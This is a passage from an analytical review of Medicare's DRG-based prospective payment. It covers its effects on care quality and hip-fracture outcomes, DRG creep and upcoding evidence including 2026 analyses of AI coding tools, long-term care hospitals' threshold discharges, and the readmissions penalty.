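Meanwhile, care inside the hospital was getting better. The reviewers' ratings improved for heart attack, stroke and heart failure, and did not change significantly for pneumonia and hip fracture. A companion paper, *Measuring quality of care with explicit process criteria before and after implementation* (1990), scored the charts against fixed criteria for what physicians and nurses should do. For the four conditions other than hip fracture, patients in the top quarter of scores had 30-day mortality 5 percent lower than those in the bottom quarter. From this link, the paper estimated that better nursing should have lowered pneumonia patients' 30-day mortality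 by 0.8 percentage points, and better thinking by physicians by 0.4. Across the four conditions, all the improvements together should have lowered it by about 1 point.

Adjusted 30-day mortality across all five conditions fell by 1.1 points, so better care accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and there is no obvious shortfall for a harmful effect of PPS to explain. Draper and colleagues conclude that improvements elsewhere outweighed any deaths from unstable discharge, which is a reasonable reading of the total. But the patients who received better care were not necessarily the ones who were discharged hastily. Saving a heart-attack patient through closer nursing does not make up for the death of a pneumonia patient who went home with a fever and died there.

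Death is also a narrow measure of harm. Draper and colleagues point out that sending more patients home in unstable condition may have meant more work for their families. Neither the charts nor Medicare's files recorded that work.

### Hip fractures

A broken hip is a good test of early discharge because much of the recovery is learning to walk again, which takes weeks. Before 1983, many patients did part of this in the hospital. A hospital paid a fixed price has a strong financial incentive to repair the bone and leave the rehabilitation to someone else.

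Fitzgerald and colleagues published the most worrying results, in 1987 and 1988. Each paper compared hip-fracture patients at a single hospital before and after PPS. The later patients had shorter stays and fewer sessions of physical therapy, and more of them ended up living in nursing homes. In the 1988 paper, the average stay fell from 21.9 to 12.6 days, and the share of patients discharged to nursing homes rose from 38 to 60 percent. Garcia and Hass later cited the lengths of stay as figures for older surgical patients and the percentages as figures for hospitals' referrals to post-acute care, without mentioning that both came from hip-fracture patients at one hospital.

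A 1989 review of 181 charts at an academic hospital found milder effects. Stays there had shortened by only 1.37 days. Patients seemed to walk less well when they left, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A year later, how well they walked and whether they still lived in a nursing home depended on which nursing home they had gone to, not on whether they broke their hip before or after PPS. Patients who went to homes with active rehabilitation walked more independently and were less likely to remain in an institution.

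This result fits quite well with that of Fitzgerald and colleagues. If the hospital stops teaching patients to walk, what happens to them depends on whether the next place teaches them. A hospital near good rehabilitation homes could discharge patients early with little lasting harm, while a hospital without such homes nearby could do the same and leave many unable to go home. Selection may also explain part of the nursing homes' apparent effect, because hospital staff tend to send the most promising patients to the homes with the most therapy.

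Both sets of results come from small samples. If the 181 patients were split evenly between the two periods, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points in the share living in nursing homes would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the 1989 review could have missed quite a large effect. Hospitals also differ widely. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Hip Fracture Outcomes in People Age 50 and Over* collected studies of particular hospitals and regions in which 24 to 78 percent of hip-fracture patients went to a nursing home, depending on local habits and what was available. Of those who went, 33 to 82 percent were still there six months later in studies of single hospitals, compared with 17 percent in data on 565 patients from two states in 1985 and 1986.

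Most studies that compared the two periods found that more hip-fracture patients went to nursing homes under PPS, but the size of the increase is less clear. In both periods, almost everyone who had lived in a nursing home before the fracture returned to one, so the increase came from people who had been living at home. Across the five RAND-UCLA conditions, Kahn and colleagues found that 4 percent more of the patients admitted from home did not go back there on discharge, and an additional 1 percent had a prolonged stay in a nursing home. Even if the increase was larger for hip fractures than the average for the five conditions, the 22-point jump at Fitzgerald's hospital was probably far from typical.

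The RAND-UCLA study had more than 2,500 hip-fracture patients of its own, from 297 hospitals, and the Office of Technology Assessment reports how many of them left with at least one instability:

| Where the patient went | Before PPS | After PPS |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 9% | 17% |
| Nursing home | 26% | 27% |
| All hip-fracture patients | 19% | 23% |

Most of these patients had new incontinence or new confusion. Nursing homes had been receiving many unstable patients all along, and that barely changed, but among patients who went home, the share with an instability nearly doubled. Early discharge was most likely to cause trouble for the unstable patients who went home, because nursing home staff may notice when a resident is getting worse, while a confused woman at home may have only an elderly husband, or nobody, to notice.

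### Hospitals that lost money and hospitals that gained

The comparisons so far are all between time periods. Cutler (1995), in *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes under Prospective Payment*, compared hospitals with each other. For all hospitals in the system, PPS stopped paying for additional treatment. At the same time, it changed the average price of a stay, which fell for some hospitals and rose for others.

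Cutler used data from New England to compare hospitals whose payments fell under the new method with hospitals whose payments rose. For example, one hospital might have received $3,500 for an average stay under the old method and another $2,500. If Medicare now pays both the 1985 urban amount of $2,972, the first loses $528 per stay and the second gains $472. Neither receives anything for an additional day in bed. If patients at the first hospital then do worse than patients at the second, the reason can't be a new drug or a bad flu season, which would affect both.

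In hospitals whose prices fell, a greater share of deaths occurred in the hospital or shortly after discharge. By a year after discharge, the difference had disappeared. So some patients died earlier than they would have if their hospital's price had not fallen, but they would have died within the year anyway. How bad this is depends on how much time they lost, and we can't tell from the one-year death rate whether that was a few days for most of them or several months.

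This finding is compatible with the RAND-UCLA result. If care got a little worse where prices fell and a little better where they rose, the national average would not change, but Cutler's comparison between hospitals would still show the difference.

In Ellis and McGuire's model, the trouble comes from the marginal incentive, because hospitals aren't paid for another day of care. But both of the invented hospitals face that incentive, so the difference between them must come from how much money they have. The earlier deaths are therefore evidence that hospitals gave worse care when they became poorer, not direct evidence that a fixed price leads to neglect. Any method of payment that cut hospitals' income could have the same effect.

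Cutler's other finding does concern the marginal incentive. Readmissions rose after hospitals stopped receiving payment for additional care, as one would expect if patients were leaving too soon. However, Cutler attributes the increase to changes in hospitals' accounting, not to patients being sicker. PPS gave hospitals a reason to change their accounting, because a second stay brings a second payment. When Medicare reimbursed costs, it made little difference whether a hospital recorded one long stay or two short ones.

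The RAND-UCLA results are consistent with this interpretation, since readmission rates did not change for any of the five conditions. But readmissions are an imprecise measure of early discharge. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a study in which 42 percent of hip-fracture patients who left the hospital alive in 1985 and 1986 were readmitted within a year. Medicare's administrators asked a panel of orthopedic surgeons which problems could have come from the fracture or its treatment, and only 5 to 10 percent of patients returned with one of those problems. Most of the other returning patients had ordinary illnesses of old age, so a modest increase in readmissions caused by early discharge could easily go unnoticed.

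Cutler's evidence on readmissions also has a weaker design than the evidence on deaths. All the hospitals lost the marginal payment, so the effect appears only as a change over time, and other things were changing too.

### How much of this was due to the payment system?

RAND and UCLA could not run a controlled experiment because PPS took effect across the whole country at nearly the same time. A simple comparison of 1981 with 1985 would mix the effects of PPS with those of other changes in between, including new drugs and better-trained nurses.

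In *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment System*, Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990) tried to get around this by looking at trends over time and at subgroups of patients and hospitals. Hospital care was improving before 1983 and kept improving afterward, so PPS doesn't explain much of the improvement. They concluded that PPS had not affected mortality but had made patients more likely to go home in unstable condition.

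The conclusion about unstable discharges is the better supported of the two. A fixed price rewards shorter stays, and the harm appeared after discharge, when the hospital was no longer paying for care. Discharge also got worse while most other care improved, so something must have affected discharge in particular, and the payment system is the obvious candidate. The implicit reviewers likewise found improvement in everything except discharge planning.

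The conclusion about mortality depends on what would have happened without PPS. If care was improving anyway, mortality should have fallen, so flat mortality at 180 days might mean that PPS did harm that offset the improvement. A before-and-after study can't rule this out. The estimate from the process scores is somewhat reassuring because it roughly matches the actual fall in 30-day mortality, but it doesn't extend to 180 days.

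Mayer-Oakes, Oye and colleagues (1988) compared Medicare patients in medical intensive care with a control group of patients aged 50 to 64 who were not on Medicare, before and after PPS. The study had only 400 patients, from three community hospitals, and the number of intensive-care beds fell by 31 percent between the two periods. A cut in beds affects patients of every age, so PPS may have affected the control group too. Most studies of this design would have the same problem, because hospitals rarely run separate wards for separate insurers.

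*Disposition at discharge and 60 day mortality among elderly people* (1990) took another approach, covering everyone in one place. It examined 5,854 hospitalizations of elderly residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota, in 1980, 1985 and 1987. Both 60-day mortality and transfers to nursing homes rose significantly under PPS. Most of the increase disappeared after adjustment for patients' age, sex, severity of illness and complexity, so the hospitals seem mainly to have been treating sicker people. Raw death rates can therefore mislead, but the conclusion about PPS depends on how well the study measured severity. Any measure that draws on recorded diagnoses could reflect the hospitals' new reasons for recording them.

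PPS also came with physician-run organizations that reviewed hospitals' charts. According to the implicit review, care may have improved because of this combination of fixed prices and oversight as well as in spite of it. If these organizations kept some hospitals from cutting further, the results understate what the fixed price would have done alone.

Finally, all of the RAND-UCLA team's later patients were in the hospital in 1985 or 1986, during the phase-in. The marginal incentive was already at full strength, because an extra day could not raise the past costs that still partly determined each hospital's rate. But the gains and losses in average price that Cutler studied had only partly taken effect. For this reason, Kahn and colleagues and Rogers and colleagues both asked for clinical monitoring to continue as pressure on hospitals' costs increased. Draper and colleagues wanted Medicare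 to collect detailed clinical data regularly for as long as PPS lasted, and wanted hospitals to assess systematically whether each patient was ready to leave.

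## How much of the rise in reported illness was real?

The RAND and UCLA researchers measured patients' sickness from charts because they suspected that hospitals' claims would exaggerate it. Medicare's case-mix index rose by 8.4 percent between 1981 and 1984, and about three quarters of that rise came from changes in how hospitals described their patients. Later in the 1980s, between half and two thirds of the yearly rise was real. The changed descriptions weren't necessarily false, though, and it is much harder to establish how much of the rise came from false ones.

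### One patient, four explanations

Take the woman with the broken hip again. At the 1985 urban amount and the 1988 weights for her operation, and leaving out adjustments, the hospital would collect

- without a complication: $2,972 × 1.6104 = $4,786
- with a complication: $2,972 × 2.1776 = $6,472

Now suppose the hospital adds one code to her claim, for anemia caused by blood loss during the operation. GROUPER moves her to the second group, and the hospital receives another $1,686. If this code appears on more and more claims, there are four possible reasons:

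1. Patients are sicker. More of them bleed heavily and need transfusions.
2. Documentation is fuller. Just as many patients were anemic before, but surgeons didn't write it down or coders left it off the claim.
3. The rules permit a choice. Her blood count is a little low, and one physician calls this anemia while another considers it normal after an operation. Similarly, if a patient comes in with two equally serious illnesses, the hospital can often make the better-paid one the principal diagnosis.
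4. The code is false. Nothing in the chart supports it.

Recording more of a patient's illnesses doesn't raise the cost of treatment, so Medicare can overpay even when the codes are accurate. Medicare bases each group's weight on the average cost of past patients in that group. If hospitals used to record only serious complications, that average is too high for a group that now includes mild ones. Medicare revises the weights every year, but by then it has already paid the higher rate.

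### DRG creep

In 1981, the physician Donald Simborg predicted that payment by DRG would lead hospitals to report more complications, an effect he called "DRG creep". According to Baker and Kronenfeld's *Medicaid prospective payment* (1990), he showed that coding errors and omissions were so common that hospitals could report many more complications just by keeping better records. His term covered honest record-keeping as well as cheating, but later researchers have also used it as a synonym for upcoding. Here, DRG creep means any rise in the case-mix index that comes from changed reporting, and upcoding means only the part that the medical record doesn't support.

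The first estimate came from RAND's *The Medicare Case Mix Index Increase* (Carter and Ginsburg, 1985), which compared Medicare's bills from 1981 and fiscal year 1984 and used a second set of hospital records to follow the years between. Of the 8.4 percent rise in the index, documentation and coding explained 6.2 points, changes in medical practice explained 2.1, and the aging of patients explained none. At the 1985 urban payment amount, those 6.2 points were worth roughly $190 per stay.

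Only part of this rise was a response to the new prices. In 1986 the same two researchers attributed a 2.8 percent rise to coding changes that PPS had caused. Diagnosis codes had mattered little for payment in 1981, so the early bills probably left out many illnesses that patients had. The Inspector General's auditors recoded a sample of charts and found errors that had raised the index by 1.9 percent, so not all of the 2.8 percent was upcoding.

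Hospitals in South Carolina reacted much faster when the state's Medicaid program, which insures people with low incomes, began paying by DRG in 1986. They reported complications for 8.6 percent of newborns in the first half of 1985 and for 27.9 percent in the year from March 1986, when the new rates took full effect. Baker and Kronenfeld thought this increase was better described as a "jump" than as "creep".

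Hospitals were paid more for newborns with complications. A newborn with "other significant problems" had a payment weight of 0.8347, nearly three times the 0.2883 for a normal newborn, and almost any complication qualified. The share of babies in that group rose sixfold. But the share who died or moved to another hospital only went from 2.6 to 2.7 percent, and the state's rate of low birth weight stayed at 86 per 1,000, so the babies were almost certainly no sicker. The reported complications may still have been real, because hospitals previously had nothing to gain by recording a baby's minor problems.

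Checking whether a reported complication is real requires reading the chart. In *How Much Change in the Case Mix Index*, Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990) recoded a national sample of 7,887 Medicare charts to explain the rise in the index between 1986 and 1987. About two thirds of the rise remained when the same experts coded both years by the same standard, which suggests that this part reflected a real change in patients. Most of the remaining third came from more complete coding, and some came from changes to the GROUPER program. The rise had brought hospitals an additional $1 billion, most of which therefore seemed justified.

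Carter and Ginsburg had left open whether hospitals would adjust their coding once and then stop. A follow-up, *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?* (Carter, Newhouse and Relles, 1991), found that hospitals kept adjusting it, and that real change explained only half of the increase in reported illness between 1987 and 1988. The real share may have fallen because Medicare changed its price list around that time, giving hospitals a new reason to record complications.

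### What hospitals did when the prices changed

Medicare adjusts its prices to follow costs, so it is usually hard to tell whether hospitals respond to the price of a diagnosis. If the price of a DRG and the cost of treating its patients both rise, either could have caused the other. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, avoided this problem by studying the 1988 change, which was not a response to costs.

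About 40 percent of DRGs came in pairs. The top group of each pair was for patients who had complications or were at least 70 years old, and the bottom group was for younger patients without complications. *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of Dafny's study, explains that Medicare dropped the age rule because patients without complications turned out to cost about the same at any age. Medicare then recalculated the prices. With the healthier older patients gone from the top groups, prices rose by an average of 11 percent for those groups and fell by 6 percent for the bottom ones. The new prices affected 43 percent of Medicare admissions.

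The extra payment for a complication rose by more than these percentages suggest. Suppose the top group of a pair had paid $5,000 and the bottom group $3,500. They would now pay $5,550 and $3,290, so the extra payment for moving a patient up would rise by about half, from $1,500 to $2,260.

Hospitals moved patients into the higher-paying DRG of a pair, especially where the price gap had widened most, and collected an additional $330 million to $425 million a year. For-profit hospitals responded most strongly. But except for elective diagnoses, Dafny found little evidence that patients in the DRGs with higher prices stayed longer, had more operations or spent more days in intensive care. Hospitals did not admit more of these patients either. They spread the extra money over care for patients in all DRGs.

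Ellis and McGuire assumed that reclassification changes payments without affecting treatment, and Dafny's results mostly support this. When the price of a diagnosis rises, a hospital can add a code in a minute. Changing how its physicians treat that illness takes far longer and may cost more than it brings in.

Dafny calls the response upcoding, but it could have included a lot of honest coding. Before 1988, a 75-year-old belonged to the top group because of her age, so coders had no financial reason to search her chart for a complication. Once the age rule was gone, finding one could bring in over $1,000. Some of the complications they then found had surely been there all along. Dafny used claims data, which can show that coding changed with the price but not whether the charts supported the codes.

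Differences between owners are somewhat harder to explain by sicker patients or more accurate coding. In a 2004 paper, Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner studied Medicare patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections, whom a hospital could place in several DRGs with quite different prices. Between 1989 and 1996, the share in the best-paid group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained nonprofit, 23 points at for-profit hospitals, and 37 points at hospitals that converted from nonprofit to for-profit. Patients are unlikely to have become sicker that much faster at the hospitals that converted. New owners might have hired better coders, who found genuine infections that the old ones had missed, but that probably doesn't account for the whole 37-point rise.

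### Inflated bills or expensive coding?

In *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (2019), Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin tried to separate the honest response from the dishonest one. *Bill inflation* means reporting codes that a sufficiently thorough audit would reverse. Under *costly coding*, patients really have the conditions, but hospitals leave some of them off the claim because documenting them takes too much work. Under either explanation, hospitals would report more complications when complications pay more, so a study like Dafny's can't be used to distinguish them.

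Electronic medical records can help show how much of the rise was real, because they make documentation easier and only some hospitals had them. The three economists used all Medicare inpatient claims from 2005 to 2009, a period that included two useful rule changes.

Before late 2007, a chronic disease was enough to put a Medicare patient in a better-paid group. Medicare then made complications harder to document, and hospitals usually had to show a new acute illness or a flare-up of the chronic one. Under the old criteria, 77.7 percent of 2006 admissions had a qualifying complication, but only 40.3 percent would have had one under the new criteria. After the change, the share of stays in the top groups rose by 1.64 percentage points at hospitals with electronic records relative to other hospitals, as we would expect if the work of documentation was holding hospitals back.

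A dishonest hospital could also use electronic records to inflate its bills, so this result alone doesn't settle the matter. But a year later, Medicare began to penalize hospitals for certain preventable complications that patients acquired during their stay, such as urinary infections from a catheter. A hospital that wanted only to raise its revenue had no reason to report more of these. Hospitals with electronic records reported more of them than other hospitals and lost money as a result, mainly because they were better at documenting whether a condition had been present on admission.

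The gain in top codes at hospitals with electronic records was also limited to patients who had not had surgery. These hospitals gained 2.21 points for those patients but fell behind by 2.03 points for surgical patients. Surgeons use electronic records less than other physicians do, so this fits the idea that the work of documentation had kept hospitals from reporting more top codes. Gowrisankaran and colleagues conclude that the evidence favors this explanation.

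That seems right for the difference that electronic records made, but it is weaker evidence of how much inflation there was overall. The comparison is between hospitals with and without electronic records, so it can't detect inflation common to both. A hospital might also report a catheter infection accurately, for fear of a lawsuit if it hid one, and still stretch a borderline blood test into anemia. Honest coding also costs the payer money. If every hospital had behaved like the early adopters of electronic records, the 2007 reform would have cost Medicare an extra $1.04 billion a year, although Medicare had meant it to cost nothing.

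### The most severe stays, 2011 to 2019

The 2007 reform also divided many diagnoses into up to three levels of severity. In *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024) tracked use of the top level over the next decade. They used data on almost 38 million hospital stays in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington State and Wisconsin, covering patients with every kind of insurance.

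Stays at the top level rose 41 percent between 2011 and 2019, from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents. To estimate how much of this increase came from changes in the patients, Crespin and colleagues measured how hospitals in a base year coded patients of a given age, sex, health on admission and length of stay, then applied those coding patterns to later patients. If coding had not changed, top-level stays would have risen only 13 percent, to 19.4 per 1,000. The remaining two thirds of the growth accounted for $14.6 billion in payments in 2019, including $4.6 billion from Medicare and $5.8 billion from private insurers.

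Crespin and colleagues use "upcoding" for any systematic move toward higher severity, accurate or not, so the $14.6 billion is an estimate of DRG creep, not fraud. They call it an upper bound because patients may have become sicker in ways that their data don't capture. Length of stay is an especially doubtful guide to sickness, since average stays fell by a quarter within a few years under PPS while patients were no healthier. If hospitals were still learning to send equally sick patients home sooner, a flat average of 4.9 days could hide an increase in severity. Letting the effect of length of stay vary with a hospital's quality and technology did not meaningfully change the result, which is some reassurance.

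The estimate of DRG creep also has errors that could make it too low. It adjusts for patients' health on admission using an index of diagnoses that hospitals themselves recorded, and that index rose by 14 percent between 2011 and 2015 and by another 19 percent between 2016 and 2019. If part of that rise was creep, the adjustment counted it as real sickness and lowered the estimate. The estimate also leaves out patients whom hospitals moved to a different, better-paid diagnosis. Two thirds is therefore better read as a middling estimate than as an upper bound, with a wide margin of error on both sides.

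Changes in particular codes are often more convincing evidence of changed coding than the rise in the total. Among patients with heart failure, the code for a sudden worsening of one chronic form of the disease appeared on 2.7 percent of stays in 2016 and 20.6 percent in 2019, a faster rise than changes in patients' health could explain.

Medicare's hospital patients did not grow older either. In *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, which covers nearly 48 million stays, the patients' average age was 78.5 in 2008 and 78.4 in 2014. Between 2008 and 2015, the average DRG weight rose from 1.50 to 1.64, and the number of recorded types of illness per patient rose from 1.70 to 2.67.

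*Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* estimates that shifts between DRGs added at least $1.2 billion to payments in 2016, compared with the mix of 2012, but reduced the average payment for sepsis by $344 per case. Labeling milder infections as sepsis would lower that average even as it raised the payment for each relabeled patient, so the reduction is not necessarily a sign of restraint.

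### Anemia without transfusions

Since about 2023, many hospitals have bought AI tools for this work. *Ambient scribes* draft the medical note from the conversation between clinician and patient. Coding tools search the notes and laboratory results for diagnoses that the hospital could bill for. In March 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers, published an analysis of its members' hospital claims by its data partner.

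In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) used claims for privately insured patients from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent at the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent at the others. They estimate that coding accounted for about a fifth of the 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024.

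They then looked at anemia from blood loss among women giving birth. Doctors often treat it with a transfusion, and claims record transfusions quite reliably, so more anemia should mean more transfusions. These are the results, with hospitals divided according to whether the share of mothers coded as anemic had grown by more than 30 percent:

| | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anemia | 4.0% | 12.3% |
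| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals went from five anemia codes per transfusion to ten. But they began with only half as much recorded anemia as the others, even though they gave nearly three quarters as many transfusions, so they had probably been missing some cases. If 8 percent is about the normal rate, almost half of their increase was catching up and the rest went beyond that rate. Transfusions are also an imperfect check, because doctors usually treat mild anemia with iron, which would barely show on a hospital claim.

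One insurer audited maternity charts at a hospital system where anemia codes had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity admissions in two years. Fewer than 20 percent of the cases it reviewed met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If those cases were typical, under 5 percent of mothers there were actually anemic, and most of the increase was upcoding. This is by far the most damaging evidence in the analysis, but it comes from a single system, which the insurer chose because it was an extreme outlier. The insurer's obstetrician also helped judge the charts, and Wennberg and colleagues don't report how many cases the audit covered.

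In a second analysis, published in September, the association put the extra costs at $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, Reuters). Secondary diagnoses account for $653 million of that. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, codes for a partial blockage of the intestine rose by 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and codes for excess acid in the body rose by 33 percent. Anemia codes also rose, again without more transfusions.

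### Everyone in this dispute has money at stake

The association's members pay these claims, so they gain if regulators or the public come to distrust hospitals' coding. Hospitals collect the payments, and the companies that make the tools sell them partly on the revenue they bring in. Wennberg and colleagues cite one that advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports the vendors' defense that their tools correct years of under-documentation. Medicare is also a payer, and in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*, Hughes (2026) quotes its administrator, Mehmet Oz, as expecting AI to "turbocharge" billing in the short term.

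The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), the hospitals' reply to the insurers, attributes the rise to an aging population, more chronic disease and the movement of simple cases to outpatient clinics. It adds that coding guidelines have changed and that AI makes coding more accurate. Simple cases have certainly moved, and Carter and Ginsburg found that changes in medical practice had a real effect as early as 1984. But nearly all women still give birth in a hospital, so neither the movement of simple cases nor aging can explain why anemia codes for new mothers tripled in three years at the fast-growing hospitals and hardly rose at the others. The association also points out that hospitals' case-mix index rose by about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024, but this can't show whether patients were sicker, because hospitals' own codes determine the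 index.

Hospitals have a stronger case when they accuse insurers of overstating illness too. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for members who are reported to be sicker, so insurers have the same incentive as hospitals to exaggerate. The HHS Office of Inspector General examined one Blue Cross plan in *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* and found that medical records did not support the plan's diagnosis codes in 247 of 271 sampled cases. The auditors had picked types of diagnosis with a high risk of error, so the plan's codes as a whole were surely more accurate than that. Hospitals also complain that insurers use automated programs to cut payments without reading the patient's chart.

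### Did AI cause the increase?

Wennberg and colleagues sorted hospitals by how fast their coding had changed, without observing which ones used AI. They inferred the role of AI from the timing, from surveys of hospitals in general, and from press releases in which vendors and hospital systems announced new tools. They did not check whether the hospitals in the press releases were the ones with fast growth. A Blue Cross Blue Shield Association release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* (2026), nevertheless estimates that $2.3 billion in spending, most of it for outpatient care, "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding.

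In September the link to AI again rested on timing, since complex coding had grown while more than 60 percent of hospital systems began using AI coding tools. The association's staff were more cautious than the headlines. Luke Chalker, who leads its data science, told CNBC that many factors contribute and that AI tools are "playing a role", according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, said there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely, according to Muoio's *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026).

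Wennberg and colleagues think the speed of the change and its concentration in particular diagnoses suggest that AI was involved. This argument is weak because the history of DRG creep shows similar changes without AI, which evidently can take as little as a memo from the billing office. South Carolina's hospitals tripled their reported complications among newborns within about a year in 1986, and use of the heart-failure code rose more than sevenfold between 2016 and 2019, before hospitals had these tools.

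Still, AI makes it much cheaper to search every chart, and if coding costs held hospitals back, this should lead to more codes. Privately insured patients may have offered the most room for additional codes. *Association of Medicare Enrollment With Increased Inpatient Coding Intensity* (2026) compares the hospital stays of the same people in Florida shortly before and after they turned 65 and joined Medicare. Hospitals recorded 0.8 more diagnoses per stay under Medicare than under patients' earlier private insurance, on top of an average of about 14. The difference was 1.0 for people who had been on Medicaid and 2.0 for those who had been paying for themselves.

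The study adjusts for age and the number of earlier hospital visits, but this may not fully account for the diagnoses that patients accumulate by returning to the hospital. Its data are from 2016 to 2018, so generative AI did not affect the result. The study suggests that hospitals used to put more effort into coding where they expected it to increase their payment. A tool that searches every chart at the same low cost would remove that difference, and private insurers would then see a sudden rise in recorded illness even if every new code were accurate.

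Christopher Whaley, a health economist who worked on the five-state study and other research on hospital coding, similarly told CNBC that many of the newly recorded diagnoses are legitimate, but that some make no difference to the patient's care and still raise the payment. To measure how much AI adds to reported illness, researchers would need to know when each hospital started using its AI tools, as Gowrisankaran and colleagues knew which hospitals had electronic records. They would also need someone without a stake in the answer to read the charts.

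## Did other payment rules and other countries produce the same behaviour?

Shorter stays and fuller coding might have been peculiar to one payment rule in one country. Other rules reward different conduct, so they test whether hospitals respond to payment more generally. If they do, a hospital that earns more by keeping a patient longer will keep her longer, and one that loses money when she comes back will either prevent her return or find a way to stop the payer from counting it. Hospitals responded very strongly to rules under which the payment jumps at a threshold they can anticipate, but much less, and possibly hardly at all, to a penalty for something they only partly control.

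### The "magic day" in long-term care hospitals

Long-term care hospitals treat very sick patients who need weeks of hospital care, such as people who have spent days on a ventilator. The category exists because of PPS. In the early 1980s about 40 hospitals, many of them former tuberculosis hospitals, had such long stays that a fixed price would have ruined them, so Medicare exempted hospitals with an average stay of at least 25 days from PPS. Three decades later there were more than 400 long-term care hospitals. A general hospital can transfer a costly patient to one of them and free the bed for someone else, and Medicare then pays both hospitals.

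In October 2002 Medicare began moving these hospitals to a fixed price as well. Officials worried that hospitals would discharge patients after a few days and collect a price meant for several weeks, so they set a threshold for each DRG at five sixths of its average stay. Before the threshold, Medicare pays roughly the daily cost. On the threshold day, which people in the industry call the "magic day", the payment jumps to the full price and then stops rising. A hospital therefore makes the most money by keeping patients until that day and discharging them soon after.

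*Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2018) studied Medicare patients in these hospitals between 2007 and 2012. Medicare's payment jumped by an average of $13,625 at the threshold, about ten times the average daily payment of $1,380 before it. Hospitals reported costs of $1,426 a day over the whole stay. At those averages, a hospital that keeps a recovered patient ten extra days to reach the threshold loses about $460 and then collects $13,625. The share of stays that ended on a given day rose from about 2 percent to 9 percent exactly at the threshold.

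Over a slightly longer period, *Strategic Patient Discharge* (Eliason, Grieco and colleagues, 2017) found that hospitals discharged 6.8 percent of patients in the three days before the threshold and 25.7 percent in the three days after it. The threshold is based on average stays, but recovery times are an unlikely explanation because the spike moved with the threshold. Among patients on long-term ventilation, there was no such spike in 2002, before the rule. Discharges spiked on day 30 in 2004, when that was the threshold, and on day 27 in 2013, by which time the threshold had moved to day 27. Recovery times would have had to shorten by exactly three days, with similar coincidences for other common diagnoses. Deaths didn't spike at all, whereas hospitals sent 6.1 times as many of these patients home on the threshold day as on the day before.

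The cluster could include both patients the hospital had held too long and patients who still needed care when the money stopped. The first group seems to be larger. Einav and colleagues found that patients who left at the threshold were healthier than those who left earlier. They were more likely to go home or to a nursing facility, and less likely to die afterward. Eliason and colleagues estimated that without the threshold, hospitals would have discharged patients about a week earlier. They also cite a press report that a case manager at a Kansas hospital refused to discharge a patient whose physician and family wanted her to leave. The hospital had calculated that discharging her would cost it $3,853.52.

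So hospitals timed many patients' discharges by payment rather than clinical need, but there is no good evidence that this killed patients. About 30 percent of these patients die within 90 days of admission, so a change in mortality should be fairly easy to detect. Einav and colleagues found no change in the death rate around the threshold or when the threshold moved. They could not rule out harm to particular groups or harm short of death, such as an infection caught during an unnecessary week in the hospital.

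The same three economists later questioned whether most patients needed these hospitals. In *Long-Term Care Hospitals* (2023), they studied what happened when one opened in a new area. Most of its patients would otherwise have gone to skilled nursing facilities, which provide similar care for much less money, and the patients did no better or did worse on every available measure. An exemption meant to protect a few unusual hospitals had created an industry that, by their estimate, wasted about $4.6 billion a year.

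### A penalty for patients who come back

Readmissions are a harder test because a hospital can't simply choose how many of its patients fall ill again. Until 2012, a hospital was usually paid again when a patient came back. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in March 2010. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments under the program to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days of a stay for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. Medicare later added other conditions. The cut applies to all of a hospital's Medicare stays, and the maximum rose from 1 percent to 3 percent.

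"Too many" means more readmissions than expected from national data for patients of the same age, sex and recorded illnesses. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* points out that about half of all hospitals will therefore always face a penalty, however much hospitals improve. A hospital that wants to avoid the penalty can look after patients better, readmit fewer of those who come back, or record more illnesses so that Medicare expects more readmissions.

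Recording more illness works by simple division. Suppose 20 percent of patients return and Medicare expected 20 percent. If fuller coding raises the expected figure to 21 percent, the adjusted rate becomes

20% × 20/21 = 19.0%

even though just as many patients came back.

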